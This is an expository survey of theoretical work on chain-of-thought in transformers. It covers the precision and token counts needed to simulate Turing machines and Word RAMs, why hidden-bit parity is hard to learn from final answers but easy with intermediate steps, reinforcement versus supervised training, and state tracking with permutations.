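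For 3 and 4, the product is $13/\sqrt{170}$, or about 0.997. Hard attention can distinguish this from 1 if the model computes precisely enough, but the gap shrinks to about $1/(2u^4)$ for neighbouring numbers near $u$, which is $5 \times 10^{-13}$ for $u = 1000$. Telling them apart takes about $4 \log_2 u$ bits, so the proof needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The hash fails at small numbers when it is rounded to standard number formats. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) compared the rounded hashes in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the hash of 7 matches the hash of 6 better than it matches itself. The same failure occurs at 61 with 32 bits and at 7875 with 64 bits.

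### What a given number of tokens can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that $t$ tokens are enough for $t$ steps of a Turing machine. They also proved limits on what a transformer can compute this way. If a transformer reads $n$ tokens and writes $t$ more, a Turing machine can imitate it in about $(n+t)^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each new token requires a comparison with all the earlier ones. The imitation needs memory proportional to $t + \log n$.

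| Intermediate tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| $n + 1$ | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including parity |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a directed graph has a path between two points |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row follows from both halves, because a polynomial number of machine steps needs only a polynomial number of tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate generating that many tokens in polynomial time. For about $\log n$ tokens, the TC0 limit described earlier is tighter than the table's.

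The construction relies on some unusual features. It uses averaging hard attention, which splits its weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and no position may attend to itself. Each layer must also be able to normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The limits on what the model can do hold with or without these features.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues, the transformer evaluates a Boolean circuit instead of running a machine. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens matches the size of the circuit. A Turing machine that runs for $t$ steps becomes a circuit with about $t \log t$ gates. The network has a fixed number of layers and bits per number, and its width grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

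The drawback is that the position encodings contain the circuit itself, so the number of stored values grows faster than the length of the text. Each input length can also have its own circuit, and circuits chosen separately for each length can solve some problems that no program can. Yang and colleagues' rules for constructions are meant to expose answers hidden in this way.

### Programs with random access

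A Turing machine is a poor model of a real computer's speed. To get from cell 1 to cell 1,000,000, its head must cross every cell in between, whereas a real computer goes straight to any address. Textbooks therefore analyse algorithms on the Word RAM, an idealised computer whose memory consists of numbered cells. Each cell holds a word of $w$ bits, where $w$ is proportional to $\log(n+t)$ for an input of length $n$ and a program of $t$ steps. Reading, writing, adding or comparing words takes one step.

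Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps on a Word RAM, ignoring constant factors. A single-tape Turing machine needs at least about 50 billion steps. In general, $t$ Word RAM steps can take about $t^2$ steps on a Turing machine, and a transformer that simulates the Turing machine would need as many tokens.

In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid this overhead by simulating the Word RAM directly. Their transformer needs $O(t \log^2(n+t))$ tokens to simulate $t$ steps, where $O$ means "at most proportional to". It needs only $O(t \log(n+t))$ for programs that don't multiply, divide or take remainders.

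They also give a lower bound of $\Omega(t \log(n+t))$ on the chain's length, where $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". If the vocabulary has a fixed size, writing out a word of $w$ bits takes a number of tokens proportional to $w$, and the chain may have to write a new word at every step. This bound applies to chains that record every step of a program, so a particular problem might have a shorter chain that skips some steps.

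For a program of a million steps, with $n$ no larger than $t$, the logarithm is about 20, and the counts without constant factors are:

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, which simple arithmetic reaches | 20 million |
| Any arithmetic, including multiplication | 400 million |
| Going through a Turing machine | 1 trillion |

The constant factors are moderate for simple instructions. With 20-bit words, an instruction that changes a single memory cell takes 87 tokens, so a program that runs a million of them takes 87 million. That is still far more than the 256,000-token context window (the longest text a model can process at once) that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example.

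### How the memory log works

In the version of the construction that is easiest to follow, the chain is a log of every write the program has made to memory. Each entry contains a marker, a binary address and a binary value. Memory holds the program's variables and, at address 0, the number of the line the program has reached.

Li, Svete and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction that adds 1 to cell 3. The log contains two entries for that cell, an older one with the value 5 and a newer one with 7. The model looks up address 0 to find the current line, then looks up address 3 and retrieves 7 because it always takes the latest matching entry. It then adds two entries, one that sets cell 3 to 8 and one that sets address 0 to the next line. With 4-bit words this takes 23 tokens, including an end-of-step marker.

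While the model is writing the 8, the log ends with an unfinished entry for cell 3, and a new lookup might find that entry instead of the 7. The model therefore does the whole calculation at the end-of-step marker, before it writes any new entries. Attention then copies the results from that marker to the following positions, where the model writes them out one token at a time.

The construction does an addition in a single pass, but it splits a multiplication into about $w$ smaller steps, as in long multiplication by hand. Each step writes its partial result to memory, which takes a number of tokens proportional to $w$. These repeated writes account for the second logarithm in the token count.

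To find the latest entry, hard attention must pick the rightmost of the positions tied for the highest score. Averaging hard attention would mix the 5 and the 7. With log-precision, a bonus that rises with position can break the tie, because its steps can be small enough that it never outweighs a match. If numbers have a fixed number of bits, the bonus must rise by at least some fixed amount at each position, say 0.01, so after a few hundred positions a recent entry with the wrong address would outscore an older entry with the right one.

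### Three versions of the Word RAM result

The memory log uses fixed-precision numbers, but the model's vectors get longer as the program does. A separate attention head retrieves each of the $w$ bits of a word, and each head needs about $w$ numbers to find its position. The model's width therefore grows with $\log^2(n+t)$, and a longer program needs weights that shorter programs never used.

Li, Svete and colleagues also give two versions whose weights stay the same at every length. Both use averaging hard attention, log-precision and the layer-norm hash, which stores a word of any size in four numbers. The difficult part is converting between the hash and the binary digits in the chain.

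To write a number $v$ in binary, the model finds the lowest bit of $v$, halves $v$, rounds down and repeats. It does the halving with attention. Each position $j$ has key $\phi(2j)$ and value $\phi(j)$, and the query is $\phi(v-1)$.

For $v = 13$, the query $\phi(12)$ matches the key of position 6 exactly, and 6 is half of 13, rounded down. For $v = 12$, the query is $\phi(11)$, which lies between the keys $\phi(10)$ and $\phi(12)$. The hashes of larger numbers are closer together, so $\phi(12)$ is the better match and the model retrieves 6 again. It then doubles the 6 and compares the result with $v$. The lowest bit is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise.

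This works only if the text already has enough positions to serve as keys. Li, Svete and colleagues therefore first rewrite the program so that no value is larger than the number of steps so far, mainly by making the program wait at the start.

The model also has to carry the halved number forward to the next token, and an ordinary token can hold only one bit. One version uses continuous CoT, in which each step passes on a vector as well as a token. The other keeps ordinary tokens but uses a hybrid model, with a recurrent layer at the bottom that carries a small memory from each position to the next. Both versions need as many tokens as the memory log, up to constant factors. Whether a plain transformer of fixed width can do the same is an open question.

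### From hard attention to softmax

Multiplying all the scores by a large factor makes softmax behave almost like hard attention, and Brösamle and Eckstein calculate how large it has to be. If the best score leads the next one by $\beta$, the total difference between the two kinds of attention over $n$ positions is at most $2n e^{-\beta}$. For 65,536 positions, a lead of 20 keeps the difference below 0.0003.

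With the layer-norm hash, the lead for cell numbers near 1000 is only $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so the scores would have to be multiplied by about $4 \times 10^{13}$. This factor rises steeply with the length of the text, and the weights must grow with it.

Brösamle and Eckstein therefore store positions in binary, with −1 and 1 as the digits. The dot product of a position with itself is then at least 2 greater than its dot product with any other position, however large the positions are, so a small factor is enough. Almost all the numbers inside their network are −1, 0 or 1. An extra feed-forward layer after each attention layer returns any value that has drifted by up to a quarter to the nearest of these three, which stops errors from softmax and rounding from building up.

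Their network also simulates a Turing machine with about one token per step, but its width and number of layers grow with $\log t$. It needs the layers to find the latest write to a cell. At low precision, it can't use tiny differences in attention scores to do this, so it runs a binary search over the earlier positions, which takes a number of layers proportional to $\log t$.

Brösamle and Eckstein calculate the limits for a network the size of GPT-3. Rounding to bfloat16 would not cause errors until about $10^{38}$ tokens, but the network's 96 layers limit the text to 65,536 tokens, enough for about 8,000 machine steps. The feed-forward layer also needs one hidden unit for each entry in the machine's table, so a machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states would barely fit.

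As Brösamle and Eckstein report, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2026) that softmax models of fixed size can imitate any Turing machine. The number of tokens can grow exponentially with the number of machine steps, though, and the number of bits grows in proportion to it. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang kept the layers, width and bits all fixed in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026). They used hard attention and position encodings that depend on how much memory the machine needs, and each machine step takes more tokens as that memory grows.

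The table below gives growth rates up to constant factors, where $s$ is the machine's memory and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that more attention heads can reduce. The last two rows count Word RAM steps, and the others count Turing machine steps.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Width | Layers | Tokens for $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Averaging hard | $\log t$ | Fixed | Fixed | $t$ |
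| Zhiyuan Li and colleagues | Softmax with rounding | Fixed | $\log t$ | Fixed | $t \log t$ |
| Qian Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | $t s^{\varepsilon}$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | $t$ | Fixed | Fixed | Exponential in $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | $\log\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $t$ |
| Li, Svete and colleagues, memory log | Rightmost hard | Fixed | $\log^2 t$ | Fixed | $t \log^2 t$ |
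| Li, Svete and colleagues, continuous CoT or hybrid | Averaging hard | $\log t$ | Fixed | Fixed | $t \log^2 t$ |

Brösamle and Eckstein also prove a version for summarised CoT, in which the model regularly summarises its progress and continues from the summary alone. In their construction, the summary contains the machine's state, its tapes and the positions of its heads. The total number of tokens is still proportional to $t$, but the text the model must process at any one time grows only with the memory the machine uses. The network's size and depth grow only logarithmically with that memory.

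They trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku solver step by step, to compare these results with trained models. A six-layer model learned to do this well with summaries, but without them it did poorly when the training puzzles needed up to 16,384 tokens. Using eight layers fixed this, whereas raising the six-layer model's precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

This fits a theory in which size matters more than precision. But extra layers could help for many other reasons, and the experiment covers only one task. A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens without summaries, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 and 9 million tokens.

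### How short a chain can be

Merrill and Sabharwal's memory limit implies a minimum chain length for some problems. If a problem needs much more memory than $t + \log n$, no log-precision transformer can solve it with $t$ intermediate tokens, whatever its weights.

Some simple tasks have sharper bounds. Suppose a prompt lists the values of a function $f$, and the model has to apply $f$ to a starting number $\ell$ times in a row. If $f(1) = 3$, $f(3) = 2$ and $f(2) = 4$, applying it three times to 1 gives 4. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer proved in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) that a transformer with one layer of hard attention needs exactly $\ell$ chain-of-thought steps. With one layer, the model can look up $f(3)$ only after writing the 3. A deeper model could do several lookups in one pass, so the exact count applies only to one layer.

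Amiri and colleagues show that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs a chain that grows at least linearly with the number of input bits to compute parity, as long as each attention head looks at exactly one position. Writing out the running parity takes one token per bit, so its length is within a constant factor of the shortest possible chain.

Their bound doesn't apply to averaging attention. One averaging head can count the 1s in the input. A second head can then use the layer-norm hash to find the position whose index equals that count and retrieve whether the index is even or odd, provided the position encodings include this information. A log-precision model built this way can compute parity without intermediate tokens.

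## Learning the parity of hidden bits from intermediate answers

A log-precision transformer can compute parity in a single pass, but transformers struggle to learn it when trained only on final answers. Theorists study this gap with a version of the task in which the model must also learn which bits affect the answer.

The input consists of $d$ random bits $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. ($d$ now stands for the number of bits, not the length of a vector.) A secret set $S$ contains $k$ of the positions, and the label is the product of the bits there:

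$$y = \prod_{j \in S} x_j .$$

The label is the parity of the hidden bits, with −1 in place of 1 and +1 in place of 0, so it is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. The set $S$ is the same for all training and test examples, so learning the task means finding $S$.

For example, take eight bits and the hidden set {1, 4, 6, 7}. If the bits at these positions are +1, −1, −1 and −1, the label is −1, whatever the other four bits are.

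A one-layer transformer with the right weights can compute the parity. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the four hidden positions, which gives an average of −½ in the example. The feed-forward layer then maps the five possible averages, −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, to +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, prove that a one-layer log-precision transformer can represent such parities with a number of hidden units proportional to $k$.

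### Why final answers are a poor guide for gradient descent

Knowing three of the four hidden bits doesn't help predict the label, because the fourth can still flip it. In general, the label has no correlation with any group of bits that leaves out a hidden one. A model that puts slightly more attention on one hidden position therefore predicts the label no better, which makes the task hard for gradient descent because it relies on small changes that help.

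The formal argument counts the candidate sets. Two different sets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the labels are uncorrelated with each other. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah used this in 2017 to bound how much the gradient can reveal. If the secret set is equally likely to be any set of size $k$, the variance of the gradient across the possible sets is at most

$$\frac{F^2}{\binom{d}{k}},$$

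where $F$ bounds how strongly the model's output responds to changes in its weights. With 64 bits, of which 32 are hidden, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is then typically less than a billionth of $F$.

Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend this argument to training on a finite number of examples. They use squared error, so a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. If the number of examples grows exponentially with $d$, a method that computes only polynomially many gradients ends with an average loss exponentially close to 1. For a polynomial number of examples, they prove a weaker bound.

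### What the hardness result assumes

A tiny signal in the gradient is useless only if something hides it. Kim and Suzuki assume that an adversary chooses a small error to add to each gradient the training method receives. Whenever the true gradient is close enough to the average over all possible secret sets, the adversary supplies that average instead, which contains no information about $S$. Rounding errors in a real computer don't work this way. Kim and Suzuki point out that an earlier theorem by Wies, Levine and Shashua, which was stated for any approximate gradient, holds only for certain adversarial errors.

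The bound for polynomially many examples is also modest. Kim and Suzuki's comparison with their own training method requires more than $d^{11}$ examples, which is about $7 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 bits. With $d^{12}$ examples, the theorem's lower bound for training on final answers is about $d^{1/4}$ gradient computations, or fewer than three for 64 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Parity is easy to learn for a method that can combine examples. Suppose the bits are 0 and 1, and let $s_j$ be 1 if position $j$ is in $S$ and 0 if it isn't. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns $s_j$. Gaussian elimination solves these equations with about $d$ examples and $d^3$ steps, or about 70 examples and 262,000 steps for 64 bits.

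Kim and Suzuki rule this out by requiring the model to process each example separately and to learn only from the averaged gradient. They also note that Abbe and Sandon had shown that neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can learn parity in polynomial time. Those networks are artificial because they are designed so that training carries out some other algorithm.

Wen and colleagues use a memory argument to prove a lower bound that doesn't need an adversary. Gaussian elimination has to store about $d$ equations with $d$ coefficients each, whereas stochastic gradient descent stores little more than the weights. If the model has fewer than about $dk/\log d$ weights and training makes only a constant number of passes over the data, doing better than a coin flip takes a number of examples exponential in $k$. With 64 bits, 32 of them hidden, $dk$ is only 2,048, so the bound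 doesn't cover practical transformers, which have far more weights.

### One gradient step with the intermediate answers

Kim and Suzuki make the problem easier by breaking it into products of two bits, arranged in a tree. For the eight-bit example, the tree adds three tokens to the input:

$$x_9 = x_1 x_4, \qquad x_{10} = x_6 x_7, \qquad x_{11} = x_9 x_{10} = y .$$

For any $k$ that is a power of 2, there are $k-1$ such products, or nodes, on $\log_2 k$ levels. The training data contain the correct value of every node. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the correct values of the earlier tokens.

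The model has one attention layer, and its scores depend only on position. The trainable weight $w_{j,m}$ is the score that position $m$ gives to position $j$. The prediction comes from the resulting attention shares $\sigma_j$ and a fixed function $\varphi$:

$$\hat z_m = \sum_{j<m} \sigma_j(w_m)\, x_j, \qquad \hat x_m = \varphi(\hat z_m), \qquad \varphi(0) = -1, \quad \varphi(\pm 1) = 1 .$$

Like the feed-forward layer in the hand-made parity network, $\varphi$ computes the parity of two bits from their average. It maps an average of +1 or −1, which means the bits are equal, to +1, and an average of 0, which means they differ, to −1. Training therefore only has to find each node's two children in the tree, whose tokens the node should average.

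All scores start at 0, so each node begins by averaging all the earlier tokens equally. Near 0, $\varphi(t)$ is approximately $-1 + ct^2$ for some constant $c$. The part of the gradient that distinguishes one position from another is then

$$-\frac{2c}{(m-1)^2} \sum_{\alpha < m} \mathbb{E}\big[x_m\, x_\alpha\, x_j\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples.

For node 9 and position $j = 1$, the term with $\alpha = 4$ is $x_9 x_1 x_4$, which always equals 1 because $x_9 = x_1 x_4$. Every other term is +1 as often as −1, so it averages to about 0. Position 4 gets the same signal, with $\alpha = 1$. Position 2 gets no signal, because no choice of $\alpha$ gives a product that is always 1.

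The squared term in $\varphi$ makes this possible. If $\varphi$ were linear, the gradient would contain only products of two tokens such as $x_9 x_1$, which average to 0 even for the right positions. A node that multiplied all four hidden bits at once would need products of five tokens.

The signal for the two children is of order $d^{-2}$, so the random variation in the averages must be smaller than that. This takes slightly more than $d^2$ examples, or about 4,100 for 64 bits.

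The numbers for the eight-bit example are easy to work out if $\varphi(t) = 2t^2 - 1$, which has the required values at 0 and ±1. Averaged over all 256 possible inputs, the gradient favours the children of node $m$ over every other position by exactly $4/(m-1)^2$. With a learning rate of 160, one step gives these scores:

| Node | Children | Tokens available | Children's lead in score | Share of attention per child |
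|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 and 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 49.99% |
| 10 | 6 and 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 49.94% |
| 11 | 9 and 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 49.67% |

The lead for node 9 is the same as in the hand-made parity network with scores of 10. The model can now compute the answer from its own outputs. The bits +1 and −1 average to about 0, so it writes −1 for node 9. The bits −1 and −1 average to about −1, so it writes +1 for node 10. These two values average to about 0, so it correctly gives −1 as the final answer.

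Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient step is enough for any hidden set, with high probability, if $d$ is large. Their adversary may disturb this gradient too, but the signal is large enough that the step still works. The result also holds when the model generates the whole chain itself at test time, even though training used the correct earlier steps. Their $\varphi$ is flat at 0 and ±1, so a small error in a node's input causes a much smaller error in its output, and errors don't accumulate.

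The theorem leaves the model little to learn, because the designers supply the tree and $\varphi$ already multiplies two bits. A much simpler method can also recover the secret from the labels by trying every pair of earlier tokens for each node and keeping the pair whose product always matches. With 64 bits and 32 hidden ones, each of the 31 nodes has at most 4,371 pairs, and about 40 examples would almost certainly rule out all the wrong ones. The theorem shows that gradient descent can also find the pairs, using more data.

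### Training on the model's own steps

Without teacher forcing, the model computes later nodes from its own earlier predictions. At the start of training, its uniform attention averages many random bits to about 0, so $\varphi$ outputs roughly −1 for every node. Nodes further up the tree then receive almost no information, and their errors can outweigh the useful part of the gradient.

Kim and Suzuki make three changes to deal with this:

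1. Each node can attend only to lower levels of the tree. The model can then compute a whole level at once, so errors pass through $\log_2 k$ steps instead of $k-1$.
2. The model also processes random bit strings without labels. If any node on a level outputs nearly −1 for all of these strings, a filter sets the nodes that depend on that level to 0. They then contribute nothing to the gradient.
3. After each update, the training procedure rounds every weight to the nearest integer. The correct weights are large enough to survive, while the small random changes in the others go back to 0.

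In the eight-bit example, the first update trains nodes 9 and 10, and the filter silences node 11. Nodes 9 and 10 then give varied outputs, so the second update can train node 11. In general, training takes $\log_2 k$ updates, one for each level. Levels already learned stay as they are, because $\varphi$ is flat around their outputs and the gradient there is close to 0.

Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to the self-consistency checks that people use with language models. But the filter only detects constant outputs, not incorrect steps, so a node that multiplied bits 2 and 3 by mistake would pass. The model trains without teacher forcing, but it is still supervised, because the loss uses the correct value of every intermediate step.

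They tested four ways of training this one-layer model on 100,000 examples of 64 bits:

| Training | 8 hidden bits | 16 hidden bits | 32 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Intermediate answers, model's own steps | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Intermediate answers, teacher forcing | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Intermediate answers, model's own steps and filter | Solved | Solved | Solved |

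The model trained on final answers ended up with nearly uniform attention, and using several layers didn't help. With the filter, the loss fell in separate stages as the model learned one level after another. These experiments used many small gradient steps and no rounding. They also kept $\varphi$ fixed, so they don't show whether an ordinary transformer would learn to multiply the bits.

### Learning the product as well

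Wen and colleagues remove some of these aids. Their intermediate steps are a running product of the hidden bits instead of a tree. The hidden bits +1, −1, −1 and −1 give the chain +1, −1, +1, −1. The feed-forward layer starts with small random weights and must learn to combine the current product with the next hidden bit.

Training goes through three phases:

1. Given the current product, the next step correlates with exactly one other token, which is the next hidden bit. The feed-forward weights pick up this correlation.
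2. The correlation produces a gradient for the attention scores, and nearly all the attention moves to that bit.
3. With the right bit in place, the feed-forward layer learns the rule for combining it with the current product.

With these steps in the training data, the number of examples needed is proportional to $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof relies on simplifications, such as fixed embeddings and a special initialization of the feed-forward weights. It also covers only values of $k$ between about $d/\log^5 d$ and $d/\log^4 d$. The upper end of this range is below 2 until $d$ is in the tens of thousands, so the evidence about smaller problems comes from experiments.

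In those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained standard GPT-2-style transformers. With 30 bits, up to four of them hidden, the number of examples that models without steps needed grew exponentially with $k$. With 100 bits, a one-layer model without steps hadn't learned the task after ten million examples once $k$ reached 4. With steps, it learned the task for $k$ from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$. At each step, a one-layer model trained on 40 bits with 20 hidden attended mainly to the hidden bit it needed.

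A model can learn parity from final answers alone if it sees the same examples many times. On 20 bits with 6 hidden, most models reached perfect accuracy after up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples. Those examples are only about 1% of the possible inputs, so the models hadn't just memorised the answers. A model trained with intermediate steps needed five passes. Repetition seemed to matter more than variety. Without these steps, a four-layer model learned the task from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. This is consistent with the memory bound, which applies only to a constant number of passes.

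In the successful runs without steps, attention slowly narrowed to a few tokens while the loss hardly changed, and then accuracy jumped. Wen and colleagues therefore argue that CoT helps by making the relevant tokens easy to find. They also found that attention in the language model Qwen2-7B was narrower on school word problems with worked solutions than on problems with only the final answers. This correlation in one family of models doesn't show that narrower attention caused better reasoning.

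### A measure of how much a step depends on

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure of this kind of difficulty called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give non-negligible information about the label. For the parity of $k$ hidden bits, the degree is $k$ if $k$ is at most half of $d$. With a running product, each step depends on the previous product and one new bit, so the degree falls to 2.

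Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that a high degree prevents learning on one task about cycles in a graph, under technical assumptions.

They also conjecture that extra tokens don't help if the training data don't specify what to write in them. The model can then compute more, but learning what to compute is just as hard. Their proof again covers only the graph task.

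A model trained on correct steps may still fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues found that models could come to depend on the number of steps in their training data. For parity, they put random spaces between the bits and had the model work out each new state from only the question and the latest state. A model trained this way on inputs of up to 30 bits also succeeded on inputs of up to 50 or 55 bits.

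### Moving the steps into the layers

If intermediate steps help a transformer learn but don't expand what it can represent, a model might be able to learn with them and then stop writing them out. Deng and colleagues developed a way to do this called implicit CoT. They train a model on full chains and then remove the steps one at a time, so the model has to do more of the computation internally.

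*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity when each stage of training removes a whole level of Kim and Suzuki's tree instead of a single step. For $k$ hidden bits, the transformer has $\log_2 k$ layers, one for each level of the tree. With 16 hidden bits, training takes 4 stages instead of 15.

In the first stage of the eight-bit example, the input includes the correct values of nodes 9 and 10, and the first layer learns to compute them. In the second stage, blanks replace these values, and the second layer learns to compute node 11 from the first layer's outputs. The trained model gives the answer in a single pass, although its input still contains $k-1$ blank positions that serve as working space.

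Training several layers at once causes a new problem. At the start, a layer with uniform attention averages many random bits to about 0, and $\varphi$ turns this into −1 almost everywhere. Later layers then receive nearly identical inputs that don't distinguish the positions that matter. Huang and colleagues solve this with gates that let each layer change only the positions for its own level of the tree.

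With these gates, one gradient step per stage is enough, each on a fresh batch of slightly more than $d^2$ examples. The theorem again depends on knowing the tree, because the gates, the attention mask and the stages are all derived from it. $\varphi$ is fixed, and training changes only the attention scores. Huang and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide the steps of a real reasoning problem into such stages.

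They also trained a four-layer version of this model on 30 bits with 16 hidden, using 500 ordinary training steps per stage. The loss rose briefly each time a level disappeared, then fell back to almost 0, and the final model reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Each layer attended to the two children of every node on its level. The final network computes parity in a single pass, so the intermediate answers mattered only during training.

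### Rewards instead of correct steps

The methods so far use supervised training, in which the data contain the correct steps. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own chains, and training makes high-reward chains more likely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for learning the parity, AND and OR of $k$ hidden bits. The paper uses the same kind of tree and one-layer model, with a fixed function suited to each task, and its theorems assume exact averages over all inputs.

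The speed of learning depends on the target for each step:

| Training | Target for each step | Updates needed for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, teacher forcing | The correct value, given correct earlier steps | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for every step | The correct value, given the model's own earlier steps | 1 |
| Supervised, model's own steps | The value in the correct chain | $\log_2 k$ |
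| Reinforcement learning, reward for the final answer | None before the last step | Signal shrinks exponentially with $d$ |

Suppose the model wrongly writes +1 for node 9 in the eight-bit example and correctly writes +1 for node 10. With a reward for each step, the model is then rewarded for writing +1 for node 11, because that is the product of the two values it wrote. In supervised training on the correct chain, the label for node 11 is still −1, which is not the product of those two values. Such labels teach the multiplication rule only after the earlier steps are correct, so the model learns one level at a time.

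Reinforcement learning therefore isn't faster in itself. If the reward compares each step with the correct chain, the model also learns level by level. Rewarding every step requires a checker that can compute the right next step from whatever the model has written, which gives about as much help as teacher forcing.

The argument about the number of possible sets also applies when only the final answer is rewarded. Lyu and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient across all $2^d$ possible sets then shrinks in proportion to $2^{-d}$.

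Training with rewards for final answers can still work if the model has already seen some worked examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies the parity of all $d$ bits, so there is no secret set. A fraction $p$ of the training sequences contain the running products, and the rest give only the answer. Ordinary training on this mixture fails if $p$ is below about one third, even though the model learns to write correct chains.

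The threshold comes from the choice between stopping and continuing after the first token. A chain starts with $x_1$, while an answer without a chain is effectively a random bit to the model, so it equals $x_1$ half the time. After writing $x_1$, the model therefore gives weight $p$ to continuing and $(1-p)/2$ to stopping. If it always picks the more likely option, it continues only if $p > 1/3$. Otherwise it stops after one token and is right half the time.

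Reinforcement learning raises the share of chains, because chains are almost always correct and short answers are correct half the time. Keeping only the correct outputs therefore roughly doubles the odds of a chain in each round. With $p = 25\%$, one round raises the share of chains to 40%, which is above the threshold. With $p = 1\%$, passing the threshold takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$, in a simplified setting with linear predictors and a reward that also checks the chain.

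In experiments on 50 bits with $p = 25\%$, transformers still guessed at random after more than ten million training sequences. Reinforcement learning then brought them to 100% accuracy within a few updates, and their outputs grew from 1 token to 50. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the models had learned to write correct chains. The rewards made the models use a method they had already learned from the rare worked examples.

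The failure without reinforcement learning also appears to conflict with Abbe and colleagues' conjecture. If the parity includes every bit, the number of −1s determines the answer, so the globality degree is constant and the task should be efficiently learnable from final answers. But ten million examples may be too few, since the conjecture is only that some polynomial number is enough.

Easy problems can play the same role as worked examples. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that rewarding final answers can teach a simplified transformer to follow a path through a graph one step at a time, if enough training problems start close to the end of the path. Without those easy problems, even exponentially long training hardly changes the model's behaviour.

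## Learning to track a changing state over long chains

Computing the parity of hidden bits is a task within TC0. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved the first training guarantee for a task outside it, assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. Theorists had already set weights by hand that solve such tasks with CoT, but nobody had proved that gradient descent finds such weights. The guarantee also covers length generalization, meaning problems longer than any in the training data.

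### The task

The task is state tracking. A prompt gives a start value and a list of actions, and the model has to work out the value after each action. Huang, Wen and colleagues use a synthetic format called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), which gives every intermediate value its own variable name. Suppose the values are 0 to 5 and each action adds a number modulo 6. A prompt could be

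$$b = a + 2, \quad c = b + 5, \quad e = c + 3, \quad a = 4 .$$

The model should continue with $b = 0$, $c = 5$, $e = 2$. The first three clauses of the prompt are action clauses. The start value and everything the model writes are value clauses. In a chain of $L$ steps, the value after step $\ell$ is $y_\ell = g_\ell(y_{\ell-1})$, where $g_\ell$ is the action for that step.

The theorems cover two families of actions. The first has $n$ values and $n$ actions, and exactly one action leads from any given value to any other. Addition modulo $n$ is the standard example, so we call these actions cyclic in this section. The second consists of all $n!$ permutations of the $n$ values. It is like a shell game with $n$ cups, where the value is the cup that hides the ball and each action shuffles the cups.

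Like parity, addition modulo $n$ is within TC0 because only the total matters, but this shortcut doesn't work for shuffles because their order matters.

### Why five cups are enough

In 1986 David Barrington proved that computing the combined effect of a list of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof turns a logical circuit into a list of permutations, where each input bit decides whether certain permutations are applied or skipped.

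An AND gate shows how this works. Let $\sigma$ move a ball from cup 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Let $\tau$ do the same with cups 3, 4 and 5. Now do $\sigma$ if the first input is true, do $\tau$ if the second is true, then undo $\sigma$ if the first is true and undo $\tau$ if the second is true. A ball that starts under cup 2 moves as follows:

| First input | Second input | After $\sigma$ | After $\tau$ | After undoing $\sigma$ | After undoing $\tau$ |
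|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| True | False | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| False | True | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| False | False | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

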